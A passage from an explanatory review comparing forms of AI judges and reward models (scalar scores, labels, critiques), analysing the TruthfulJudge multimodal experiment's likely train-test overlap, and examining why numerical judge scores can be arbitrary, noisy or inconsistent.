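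Critiques may also reduce the amount of preference data a judge needs. The 8B judge averaged 84.2 after training on 20,000 pairs, while Skywork's scalar model with the same base averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks after training on more than 20 million. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench and JudgeBench, and the critique judge's higher average comes entirely from RM-Bench.

Wu and colleagues' judge can also give a label first and write a critique only when its confidence is low, meaning that the probabilities of A and B are close and too much probability goes to other tokens. This kept the 8B average at 84.3 and used 22.5% fewer tokens. On JudgeBench it saved only 6.2% of tokens, because the judge's confidence was seldom high enough to skip the critique.

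### Biased and noisy training data

Ye and colleagues tested directly whether critiques protect a judge from misleading training data. They used pairs of answers to math problems, one correct and one wrong, and altered a chosen share of the training pairs. In one version, GPT-4o rewrote correct answers in a conversational style and wrong answers in a formal one. In the other, it lengthened correct answers by adding a rephrased copy of their text. A judge could therefore pick the correct answer in these pairs from style or length alone. The adversarial test reversed the pattern, giving wrong answers the style or length that had marked correct ones in training.

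Con-J held up better than a scalar model when the training pairs were biased. It also did significantly better than a version of Con-J trained and tested without critiques once more than 20% of the training pairs had the style bias, or more than 33% had the length bias. On the original test set, the two versions of Con-J did about equally well.

They think the critique helps because it gives the model a second thing to learn. The preference label may reward length, but a critique written by the model itself can still discuss whether the calculation is correct. Learning to produce both makes it harder for the model to rely on length alone. The critique did not help on the original math test, possibly because the answers already contain worked steps, so the judge can follow the reasoning without writing its own.

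Think-J's results with naturally noisy data agree with this. Huang and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into four groups by how clearly another reward model separated the chosen response from the rejected one. A scalar judge did as well as Think-J or better on the two cleaner groups. When it was trained on the two noisier groups, its accuracy dropped sharply, in some cases below chance, while Think-J's remained fairly stable.

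### Creative writing

LitBench is the clearest case of critiques making judges less accurate. Scalar and label-only judges both agreed with Reddit votes on about 78% of pairs, but judges that wrote a critique first agreed on only 72%. Larger critique judges reached 74%, while label-only judges barely improved with size. Fein and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise when a judge assesses stories.

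Another explanation is that these judges learned by imitating GPT-4.1, a method that also worked badly for Mahan and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues' experiment supports this. They used LitBench stories too, but had a 32B judge relabel them and trained smaller judges to predict its verdicts. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate than bare-label judges at every size from 0.6B to 14B. The training method made an enormous difference for the 4B judge:

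| Training of the 4B reasoning judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitation of its own correct reasoning | 60.7% |
| Imitation of a 32B model's reasoning | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.2% |

So reasoning doesn't have to hurt a judge's performance on creative writing, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because predicting another model's verdict may be easier than predicting votes. The 32B judge itself agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of pairs.

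Imitation also gives mixed results outside creative writing. Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train one judge to imitate correct judgments with reasoning and another to give only labels. With Llama, the reasoning judge matched the label-only judge on one dataset and scored 20 points higher on the other, where the label-only judge had collapsed. With Qwen, the reasoning judge scored 2.7 points higher on one dataset and 3.7 points lower on the other. Critiques combined with DPO or reinforcement learning gave more dependable gains.

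### When the judge supplies training rewards

As with scalar reward models, a more accurate judge isn't always a better source of rewards. Raychev and colleagues used their judges to train Qwen 3 models to write stories. Each model wrote two stories per prompt, and a judge compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped the pair if the two verdicts conflicted. Otherwise, they used DPO to make the preferred story more likely, and the updated model then wrote new stories for the judge to compare.

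The 32B judge rated the writers on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a rating. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained by a bare-label judge reached a higher peak rating than the one trained by a reasoning judge, although the reasoning judges were more accurate. With a 4B judge and a 4B writer, the peak was 961 for the bare-label judge and 803 for the reasoning judge. The writer trained by the reasoning judge then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writer reached with an untrained reasoning judge. Some earlier, less accurate versions of the reasoning judge also gave better rewards than the final one.

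These results look like over-optimization, and the judge's accuracy on the original human stories did not predict it. But the 32B judge that rated the writers was also a bare-label judge, so it may share preferences with the smaller bare-label judges. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

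## The TruthfulJudge experiment on all four forms

An experiment that compared all four forms on answers about misleading pictures produced one of the largest reported advantages for critique-then-label judges. Ji, Fang and colleagues first described it in *The Mirage of Multimodality* in May 2025. Fang and colleagues published a later version of the paper, *When Slower Isn't Truer*, at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, with the same results for the four forms.

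### Misleading pictures and paired answers

The TruthfulVQA benchmark has 5,000 images. Annotators collected about 4,500 of them from the web, and image generators produced the rest. Most are likely to lead to a wrong answer, such as a picture of a horse with six legs, or of a small boat that looks as big as a ship when seen from the air. Each image has three questions of increasing difficulty. The first is a plain question, such as how many people are in the picture. The second contains a misleading suggestion, such as asking how far the sun is from a person's foot. The third builds on a false premise, such as asking whether horses can play the accordion now that they are as intelligent as five-year-old children. Average accuracy across more than 50 models fell from 81.9% on the first level to 55.4% on the second and 45.0% on the third.

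To collect data for a judge, the team had four models answer a sample of the questions in their own words. Each answer appeared in at least three comparisons. Two raters judged each comparison without knowing which models had written the answers. They picked the better answer, tagged errors such as misreading an illusion, and gave each answer a score from 0 to 10 with a written reason of at least 60 words. Senior reviewers settled disagreements. This produced about 7,900 preference pairs. The team used about 7,100 for training and 812 for testing.

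The team used supervised fine-tuning to train TruthfulJudge from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a 7B model that reads images and text. The training data contained critiques, labels and confidence values. They compared it with judges of the other three forms built from the same model. The table shows accuracy on the 812 test pairs.

| Form | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
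| Scalar reward | 47.8% | 72.1% | +24.3 |
| Critique-then-score | 43.7% | 55.8% | +12.1 |
| Bare label | 54.9% | 57.5% | +2.6 |
| Critique-then-label | 54.2% | 88.4% | +34.2 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that explicit critiques are important and that scoring is an arbitrary and inconsistent way to judge truthfulness about images. They write that scores are sensitive to minor details of a response and can produce asymmetric evaluations, and that critique-then-label is better for accurate and unbiased judgments. In the May 2025 version, they wrote that they believed this last point. In the later version, they wrote that the findings suggest it, though the numbers didn't change.

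### Sampling error

The critique-then-label judge's lead over the bare-label judge is far too large to be explained by which pairs happened to be in the test set. An accuracy p on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 812 pairs, that is 1.1 points for the critique-then-label judge and 1.7 for the bare-label judge. The lead is 30.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. The critique-then-label judge also leads the scalar model by 16.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.9.

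The test pairs aren't fully independent, because the same answer appears in several comparisons. But even if they were equivalent to only a third as many independent pairs, the lead over the scalar model would still be almost five standard errors. The bare-label judge's 2.6-point gain from fine-tuning is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

### Neither critiques nor labels helped on their own

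Arranged by critique and output, the results after fine-tuning look like this:

| | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 72.1% | 57.5% |
| Critique | 55.8% | 88.4% |

Adding a critique raised accuracy by 30.9 points for labels but lowered it by 16.3 points for numbers. Switching from a number to a label raised accuracy by 32.6 points with a critique and lowered it by 14.6 points without one. Only the judge that combined a critique with a label did well, but the scalar model, which only scores, came second, so scoring itself probably doesn't explain the poor result of critique-then-score.

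Writing a critique didn't help before fine-tuning either, since the base model scored 54.2% with one and 54.9% without. The benefit of critiques for TruthfulJudge must therefore come from what it learned in fine-tuning. The base model's result is unsurprising given others in the same paper. Five chat models lost 2.8 to 8.3 points of accuracy on TruthfulVQA when told to reason step by step, and reasoning models did worse than the chat models they came from. Fang and colleagues think reasoning models settle on one reading of a picture too early and then elaborate on it.

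The bare-label result is the strangest of the four. The scalar model learned a lot from human preferences on these answers, while the bare-label judge learned almost nothing. In the text-only experiments of Mahan and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues, the two forms were about equally accurate on familiar prompts after training. The team may have trained the bare-label judge badly, for instance with an unsuitable learning rate. This is only an inference, but the paper gives no reason to rule it out. Its appendix describes the training of TruthfulJudge but not that of the other three judges.

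Ties may also affect the results, since the judging prompt allows them. GPT-4o's accuracy of 57.0% and kappa of 0.32 on these pairs imply a chance agreement of about 37%, whereas two equally common labels would give 50%. Chance agreement would be near 37% if GPT-4o called a tie on roughly a quarter of the pairs and the human labels contained few ties. If the untrained 7B judge behaved similarly, part of its improvement came from learning to choose one answer instead of calling a tie. The paper doesn't report tie rates, so this too is an inference.

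### The same four forms on other data

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful later check because it also trained all four forms from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It used about 200,000 preference pairs from existing collections, and GPT-4o wrote example reasoning for the judges that needed it. The table gives accuracy in percent on two benchmarks of paired answers about images. The last column is the part of VL-RewardBench on hallucination, meaning claims about things the image doesn't show.

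| Form | Training | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | Hallucination part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | Preference pairs | 70.0 | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| Critique-then-score | Critiques and preference pairs | 60.4 | 62.8 | 66.1 |
| Bare label | None | 58.7 | 53.1 | 58.3 |
| Bare label | Supervised fine-tuning | 71.2 | 73.1 | 77.2 |
| Critique-then-label | Supervised fine-tuning | 68.3 | 64.1 | 72.3 |
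| Critique-then-label | Reinforcement learning added | 76.8 | 71.4 | 85.7 |

Here the label-only judge gained 12.5 and 20.0 points from training and ended up close to the scalar model. This makes it seem even more likely that the gain in the TruthfulJudge experiment was only 2.6 points because of a training problem rather than a limit of the label-only form.

The critique-then-label judge trained only by imitation, the method behind TruthfulJudge, did worse than the bare-label judge on both benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, it came first on one benchmark but still trailed the scalar and bare-label judges on the other. On hallucination, the part most similar to TruthfulVQA, it led the bare-label judge by 8.5 points and the scalar model by 7.3. Critiques therefore plausibly help with misleading pictures, but the 8.5-point gap is much closer to the text-only results than to 30.9.

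Its largest leads over the scalar model on Multimodal RewardBench were in safety and bias (99.6% to 42.9%) and coding (79.6% to 49.3%). Zhang and colleagues think these leads come mainly from knowledge the base model already has, and that a scalar model trained on suitable data could catch up. They chose a scalar model for their own reward model, partly because it needs less computation during reinforcement learning.

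Critique-then-score did badly in both experiments. But critiques clearly helped the multimodal judge of this form in MM-RLHF, where GPT-4o expanded notes written by people. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result in their own version to the lack of human critiques. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), which presents another multimodal reward model, also describes this form as heavily dependent on critique quality and uses a scalar output layer instead.

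### What the critiques added to the labels

GPT-4o wrote each training critique from a prompt that included the human label, the raters' error tags and a reference answer. If one answer was right and the other wrong, GPT-4o had to point out the mistake. A text search then checked that the critique matched the human label.

The critiques therefore contained information that the labels did not. One question in the paper's annotation material asks how many boards are in a picture. The reference answer is seven, and the four models answered two, six, five and seven. For the pair "seven" and "six", a label records only which answer won, while a critique can state that there are seven boards and that the losing answer missed one. A judge trained on such critiques sees thousands of short explanations of what the pictures show and how answers go wrong.

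This might be a good reason to train judges on critiques, since a developer who has reference answers and error tags should use them. But it makes the experiment a poor test of whether the form of the verdict matters. The scalar and bare-label judges could have learned from the same information, for example by predicting the error tags as an extra training task, but the paper doesn't describe trying this. It also doesn't explain where the critique-then-score judge's training critiques came from, so that judge may have had better or worse examples than TruthfulJudge.

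The extra information also doesn't guarantee good results on unfamiliar prompts, as Mahan and colleagues found with critiques written to justify a known label. TruthfulJudge's 812 test pairs come from the same collection as its training pairs.

### Possible overlap between training and test questions

The paper reports a 90–10 split but doesn't state whether the team kept questions or images separate. If they split the data by pair, the same question could appear in both parts.

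With a random split, nearly every test question would also have appeared in training, with the same picture and often one or both of the same answers. Four answers to a question form six possible pairs, and the team probably used all six for most questions, since each answer took part in at least three comparisons. For any test pair, the chance that a random split also put the other five in the test set is about 1 in 100,000.

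In the boards example, suppose the pair "two" and "five" is in the training set. GPT-4o's critique could mention that the correct number is seven. If "six" and "seven" is a test pair, a judge that remembers the critique can pick "seven" without counting. The label for the training pair doesn't give a bare-label judge this help. A scalar model could instead benefit by learning which individual answers tend to win and recognizing them in new pairs. Overlap might explain why the scalar model did much better than the bare-label judge, but it doesn't explain the poor result of critique-then-score.

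The team trained TruthfulJudge for eight passes through the data, which gave it plenty of opportunity to memorize the training critiques. The training loss reached 0.01, and if this is the usual average per token, the judge gave each token a probability of about 99%. The paper's sample critique is a little over 100 words, or perhaps 130 tokens, so the judge would reproduce a critique of that length word for word about one time in four. A model that predicts text this well has normally memorized it.

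If the team split the data by question, the 88.4% result is much stronger than this suggests, because memorization alone can't produce that score on new questions. Some evidence points to useful judging ability. When TruthfulJudge compared answers by GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, its agreement with human evaluators was between 0.89 and 0.91. Ji and colleagues reported about 0.63 to 0.74 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the paper doesn't establish that these comparisons used new questions either.

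### The missing reference answer

The instructions in the sample training item tell the judge that it will receive a reference answer and should compare the responses with it, but the input has only the picture, the question and the two responses. The critique that the judge must learn to write still states that both responses agree with the reference answer.

The sample suggests that the test inputs did not include reference answers. The model card for PKU-Alignment's *TruthfulJudge* doesn't mention a reference answer in its instructions or include one in its example input. If the test inputs had included them, the judge could often have just compared text, and 88.4% would be much less impressive. The likelier problem is that training taught the judge to refer to an answer that wasn't in its input. It could recall that answer from other critiques if the question was familiar, but would otherwise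 have to work it out from the picture.

### Consistency was not part of the comparison

Fang and colleagues describe scoring as inconsistent, but they report only accuracy in their comparison of the four forms. They didn't measure order consistency, and they reported no repeated runs for the other three fine-tuned judges. Low accuracy doesn't show that a judge is inconsistent, because a judge can make the same errors every time. A scalar reward model would pass tests of both order consistency and repeated runs by design.

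A separate table compares TruthfulJudge with four general models, all of which wrote a critique and then a label. The measure of consistency across repeated runs is the entropy of five verdicts on each pair at temperature 0.7, where lower is better.

| Judge | Accuracy | Entropy of repeated verdicts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulJudge | 88.4% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
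| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.8% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.5% | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.2% | 0.15 | 0.25 |

TruthfulJudge was less stable than every general model except GPT-4o, even though the paper calls it self-consistent. If the figures are in bits, its average of 0.19 could mean that verdicts split four to one on about a quarter of pairs and were unanimous on the rest. Gemini's share of split pairs would then be about 14%. This variation isn't necessarily harmful, but it doesn't support the idea that writing a critique before the label makes verdicts more stable.

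TruthfulJudge had by far the lowest calibration error, which is somewhat surprising because GPT-4o invented its confidence values. GPT-4o was instructed to write them as if it didn't know the human label, and to assign a low or medium value from time to time for variety. The paper doesn't report calibration for the other three forms, so we can't conclude from this result that the form of the verdict was responsible.

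A specialized 7B judge could beat the general models of 2024 on this dataset. All four general models are now old, so their scores don't show how the judge would compare with the models of late 2026.

### Other multimodal judges that choose

Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *MR. Judge*, trained a judge to reason about two to four responses and then choose the best. They took answers from existing training data and had a model insert plausible errors to create worse versions, rather than collecting human preferences. A text-only reasoning model then wrote the example judgments. It received a description of the image and, like GPT-4o in the TruthfulJudge project, the correct choice as a hint. Another model then removed all references to the hint and replaced mentions of the description with mentions of the image. This cleaning addresses the kind of mismatch found in TruthfulJudge's sample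 critique.

The 7B judge scored 70.3% on VL-RewardBench after imitating these examples, 72.7% after reinforcement learning without them, and 75.5% after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 65.8%. A majority vote over ten runs raised the 7B judge's score to 79.5% and a 3B version's score from 72.2% to 76.3%.

These results are good, but a scalar model can match them. When the three parts of VL-RewardBench count equally, MR. Judge scores 71.1% in a single run, while Zhang and colleagues' scalar model of the same size scores 75.6%. The two models were trained on different data, and Pi and colleagues didn't train a scalar or label-only judge on MR. Judge's data.

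MR. Judge also shows that the gold label depends on the rules. Under its training prompt, the more detailed of two accurate, harmless responses is better. On the pair about the two people in a picture, this rule favors response B, while TruthfulJudge's training label is A. A specialized judge partly learns which of two good answers its developers prefer, and a general model can't be expected to guess this.

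In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took about 40,000 labeled pairs that came with critiques written by GPT models and kept only the image, question, responses and label, because they worried that a judge trained on the critiques would just reproduce GPT's opinions. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for the correct label and less for putting its reasoning and verdict in the required format.

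| Judge based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 52.1% | 71.8% |
| Trained, reasoning first | 61.5% | 74.7% |

As in the TruthfulJudge experiment, reasoning added little or nothing before training. After training, the judge improved by 9.4 and 2.9 points without using critiques from other sources. But Wang and colleagues didn't train a version that answered directly, so the gain could have come from the preference data, the reasoning or both.

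### An experiment that would isolate the form of the verdict

A better experiment would split the data by image, so that no image appears in both training and testing. It would also give every judge the same information. The simplest way is to have a model write the critiques without seeing the label, reference answer or error tags. Alternatively, the judges without critiques could also learn to predict the tags and reference answers.

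The most informative comparison would be between two judges that read both responses and write the same kind of joint critique, after which one outputs a label and the other outputs a score for each response. Since both would see the same input and learn from the same critiques, any difference would come from the type of verdict. Adding a second pair of judges that output a label or two scores without a critique would separate the effect of the critique from the effect of the label. Adding an ordinary scalar model and a critique-then-score judge that reads one response at a time would show the effect of seeing both responses.

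Each judge would need its own learning rate and number of training passes, chosen on a third set of images, and several training runs to measure how much results vary by chance. The test would present every pair in both orders, repeat the runs, and give half credit for ties. It should also use more than 812 pairs. If two judges are each about 75% accurate, around 3,750 independent pairs would bring the standard error of the difference down to one percentage point, enough to detect the gaps of a few points that are common in text-only studies.

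## Why scores can be arbitrary

Fang and colleagues called scoring an arbitrary and inconsistent way to judge responses. This could refer to several faults. A judge may use its scale differently after an irrelevant change to the prompt, give the same number to two responses that it could tell apart in a direct comparison, or give a single response different numbers on different runs.

Scores from scalar reward models are arbitrary in a milder sense. They have no fixed zero point, but the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is still meaningful. The problems in this section mainly affect scores that a judge writes as text.

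### No fixed anchor

A rubric is supposed to fix the scale by describing what each score means. If judges followed only these descriptions, renumbering them would not change any judgment. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale, so that 1, not 5, meant excellent, and then converting each reversed score s back to the usual scale as 6 − s. They also ran each judge twice on the original scale, because some scores change even when the prompt stays the same.

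The table shows how often the scores matched exactly on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that judges score from 1 to 5.

| Judge, at temperature 0 | Original scale twice | Original and reversed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% |

Reversal lowered agreement by 17 points for Gemma 4 and only 4 for GPT-5.4, although the two look equally robust in the last column. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement fell by more than two points in 30 of 35 cases. On SummEval, reversal had the least effect for six of the seven judges when they scored whether the summary's claims follow from the article, which a judge can check line by line. It had more effect on coherence and relevance, which need an overall impression.

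A shift in scores doesn't always change which response wins. If response A leads by half a point and renumbering lowers both scores by one point, A still wins, but if it lowers only A's score, A loses by half a point. On BiGGen-Bench, a set of tasks with their own rubrics, five of the seven judges ranked the competing systems identically in both directions. For GPT-4o mini, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.29.

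In tests on response pairs, averaging the two directions raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases, including from 82.8% to 85.9% for Gemma 4 on RewardBench. Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties, since the average of two whole numbers can fall on a half point.

Smaller changes to the prompt can also change scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that adding one example of a 4-point response to a judge's prompt changed its scores for unrelated responses. In the paper's tests, listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset. Replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals changed 16% to 23%. Qwen 3 8B was less stable, and the reversed list changed up to 46% of its scores.

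These figures overstate the effect of the prompt, because Li and colleagues compared each altered prompt with one ordinary run and didn't subtract the changes that repeating the ordinary prompt would produce. Most of GPT-4o's changes were only one point. Its correlation with human scores on BiGGen-Bench barely changed, from 0.567 with the usual list to 0.584 with the reversed one and 0.563 with letters. A judge can therefore be off by a point on many individual responses and still be about as useful for comparing large groups of them.

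Adding a reference answer labeled as a 5 had a much larger effect. It changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores, but it also made them more accurate, so the changes came mostly from new information, not arbitrariness. Reference answers with lower labels moved several other judges' scores toward those labels.

Judges are also biased toward particular numbers. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5, while GPT-4o tended to give a 4. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) estimates this bias by asking the model for random numbers, then corrects for it when the model judges. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) likens choosing a score from a rubric to answering a multiple-choice question, and finds that six judges tended to choose options at particular positions in the list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey,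 cites evidence that slightly rewording a rubric changes safety judges' verdicts even when the behavior they judge stays the same.

A direct comparison avoids part of this problem because the second response gives the judge a reference point. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, needed numerical ratings of qualities such as how floral a wine is. They had a model compare wines in pairs and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to its choices. This consistently gave better ratings than asking the model to rate each wine on its own.

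### Coarse scales hide differences

On a five-point scale, a judge's most likely score can be 4 for both response A and response B, even though its average score is 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen on any such scale. Suppose a judge gives the score m with probability 1 − ε and another score a with probability ε. If ε is below 0.5, the most likely score is m, whatever a is. The average, m + ε(a − m), depends on both a and ε. In the example, m is 4, ε is 0.4, and a is 5 for response A and 3 for response B.

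Ties are common because judges use only part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score the chosen and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts separately. On a scale from 1 to 10, some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. The table shows how often the scores agreed with GPT-4's preferences, tied or disagreed.

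| Judge | Scale | Agreed | Tied | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM 2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM 2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale removed many ties for both judges, but only Llama benefited. Its share of correct verdicts rose by 11.1 points and its share of wrong ones by 4.3. For InternLM the increases were 17.4 and 17.8 points, so it was right on only about half of the ties it resolved. A tie on a coarse scale can therefore mean either that the scale is too coarse to show a real difference or that the judge cannot reliably pick the better response.

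### Noise reverses close comparisons

Even when scores can take any value, random error can put the worse response ahead. Suppose response A deserves a score 0.2 higher than response B, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so B comes out ahead with probability Φ(−0.2 / 0.71) = 0.39, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If A deserves a score 1 point higher, this probability falls to 0.08.

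An error of 0.5 is realistic. With errors of that size, a response that deserves exactly 4 would get a 4 after rounding on 68% of runs. When Girrbach and colleagues scored each response ten times at temperature 0.7, the most common score came up on about 40% to just under 80% of runs, depending on the judge.

Averaging several runs reduces this kind of error. The 39% error rate falls to 29% with four runs per response and to 13% with 16. But averaging can't correct an error that recurs on every run, such as a preference for long responses.

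Judging both responses together can also help, even without averaging. If the judge is too strict about both in the same way, the error cancels when it compares them. In the example, a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors would lower the error rate from 39% to 26%.

Pairwise labels can also vary between runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better conversation or calls a tie, Qwen 3 32B gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Even if two of the three runs agreed in every other case, the average agreement between two runs would be 74%. The other two models were less consistent.

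On a test of whether summaries contradict their source articles, a majority vote over the three runs raised Qwen's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6% and that of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model from 69.8% to 72.3%. Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that turning off random sampling hurts accuracy, but the losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the normal variation between runs.

Turning off sampling doesn't always make a judge repeatable. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, agreement between two identical runs at temperature 0 ranged from 64% to 98%. A likely reason is that tiny numerical differences in the computation can change one word early in a long output, which then changes the text that follows.

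### When scores and comparisons conflict

Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's scores contradict its own direct comparisons. They built about 10,800 response pairs from 580 MT-Bench and ArenaHard questions, with quality spread evenly over the scale. Each judge scored each response on its own from 1 to 5 and also compared each pair in both orders. If the two orders gave different verdicts, the comparison counted as a tie.

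The table shows the share of pairs in conflict, meaning that the higher-scoring response does not win the comparison, or that the scores tie but the comparison has a winner. G-Eval is a 2023 method that also uses the probabilities of the possible scores.

| Judge | Whole-number scores | G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
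| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

TrustJudge asks for a score on a scale of up to 100 and averages over the judge's score probabilities. For the 70B judge, the full method lowered conflicts to 14.89%, compared with 17.08% for averaging on the five-point scale and 17.94% for a 100-point scale. But the older G-Eval method already achieves about nine tenths of the improvement, so most of the improvement comes from using the probabilities at all.

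The 23.32% includes pairs where the judge gave both responses the same score and then preferred one, so it isn't the share of pairs where the judge preferred the lower-scored response. In the earlier example, both responses get a 4 but average 4.4 and 3.6, so the pair counts as a conflict if the judge correctly prefers A. The judge's opinion is the same when it scores and when it picks a preference, but the whole-number scale can't express it. The judges also ran at temperature 1, so random variation probably caused some of the conflicts.

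Average scores rarely tie. If two responses average 3.91 and 3.90 but tie in a direct comparison, the pair counts as a conflict unless the developer treats small gaps as ties.

TrustJudge's averaging formula applies a softmax to the probabilities themselves instead of dividing them by their sum, which pulls every score toward the middle of the scale. On a five-point scale, a judge that puts all its probability on 5 would get an average of 3.5. This mostly preserves the order of the responses, which is all the conflict measure uses. But the ordinary average is better for a developer who wants scores that match the rubric.

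The conflict rate also depends heavily on the task. When the 70B judge rated factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately on 120 ArenaHard questions, the conflict rate rose to 52.20%, and TrustJudge lowered it only to 41.47%. In a test of three smaller judges by category, TrustJudge did not change the conflict rate in math.

A reasoning model, an 8B Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had conflicts on 58.75% of pairs, compared with 29.73% for the ordinary 8B Llama. Wang and colleagues suspect that its training on math damaged its ability to judge. The result covers a single early model, and Jayarao and colleagues found that Qwen 3 judges were more accurate and more consistent when reasoning was turned on.

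Better scores may also help in training. Wang and colleagues used a judge's scores to choose preference pairs for training an 8B Llama chatbot. The chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.16% with averaged 100-point scores and 20.93% with whole-number scores.

### When comparisons don't fit together

Direct comparisons can also be inconsistent, because they can form cycles. Wang and colleagues tested groups of four or five responses. They counted a group as inconsistent if the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, or if it tied A with B and B with C but not A with C.

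With Llama 3.1 70B, 15.22% of the groups of five and 7.23% of the groups of four were inconsistent. The rate grows with group size because a group of five contains ten sets of three responses, while a group of four contains four. The 7.23% rate for groups of four could result from violations in as few as 1.8% of the sets of three.

Most violations involve ties, and a sensible judge can produce them. Suppose three responses deserve scores of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4, and the judge can't tell apart responses that differ by less than 0.3. It ties the lowest with the middle one and the middle one with the highest, but prefers the highest to the lowest. The group counts as inconsistent even though each verdict is reasonable.

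Other ties come from the experimental method, because the baseline records a tie when the judge gives opposite verdicts in the two response orders. TrustJudge instead adds up each outcome's probabilities from both orders and chooses the outcome with the highest total. This lowered the inconsistency rate from 15.22% to 4.40% for groups of five and from 7.23% to 1.94% for groups of four. Weak judges have the most to gain, as shown by Llama 3.2 3B, whose rate fell from 54.69% to 17.76%.

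The 70B judge's comparisons became far more consistent with one another, but its accuracy rose only from 80.42% to 81.61%, which suggests that the change mostly resolved ties. The 3B judge's accuracy rose more, from 72.06% to 78.91%.

### Scores from a model's internal signals

Girrbach and colleagues tested three ways to score a response from a model's internal signals, without sampling any text:

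- Weighted score: the developer asks for a number from 1 to 10 and averages over the judgment distribution.
- Probability of "yes": the developer asks whether the response is good and uses the probability that the next word is "yes".
- Probe: the developer trains a small classifier on the model's hidden state to separate good responses from bad ones. This is close to a scalar reward model whose base model stays frozen.

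All three give real numbers, so ties are rare, and none involves a random draw. The table shows average accuracy on ten sets of preference pairs. For written scores, the researchers broke ties at random. A dash means they didn't test the combination.

| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
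| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |

Weighted scores improved three of the four judges by four to six points. They helped the judges tell responses apart but did not make the scores themselves more meaningful. On benchmarks where people or GPT-4 had rated single responses, Llama's weighted scores had an average correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, compared with 0.61 for its written scores.

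The advantage of weighted scores was clearer when the judge had to rank many responses, as in best-of-N sampling. For 1,000 prompts with responses from 22 models, Llama's written scores correlated at 0.30 with a ranking by GPT-5 mini, while its weighted scores correlated at 0.45.

Qwen 3 14B's weighted scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the same ranking, though its written scores had 0.40 and its probe 0.46. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated output probabilities. Their formula may also have contributed, because it doesn't rescale the probabilities of the ten numbers to add up to 1. If a judge puts 70% of its probability on 8 and 30% on a token that isn't a score, the response gets 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 instead of 8, for a reason unrelated to its quality.

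A score can be arbitrary even when it has no random variation. It makes sense for a developer to test internal signals on labeled pairs for the specific model before relying on them.

### Evidence in favor of scores

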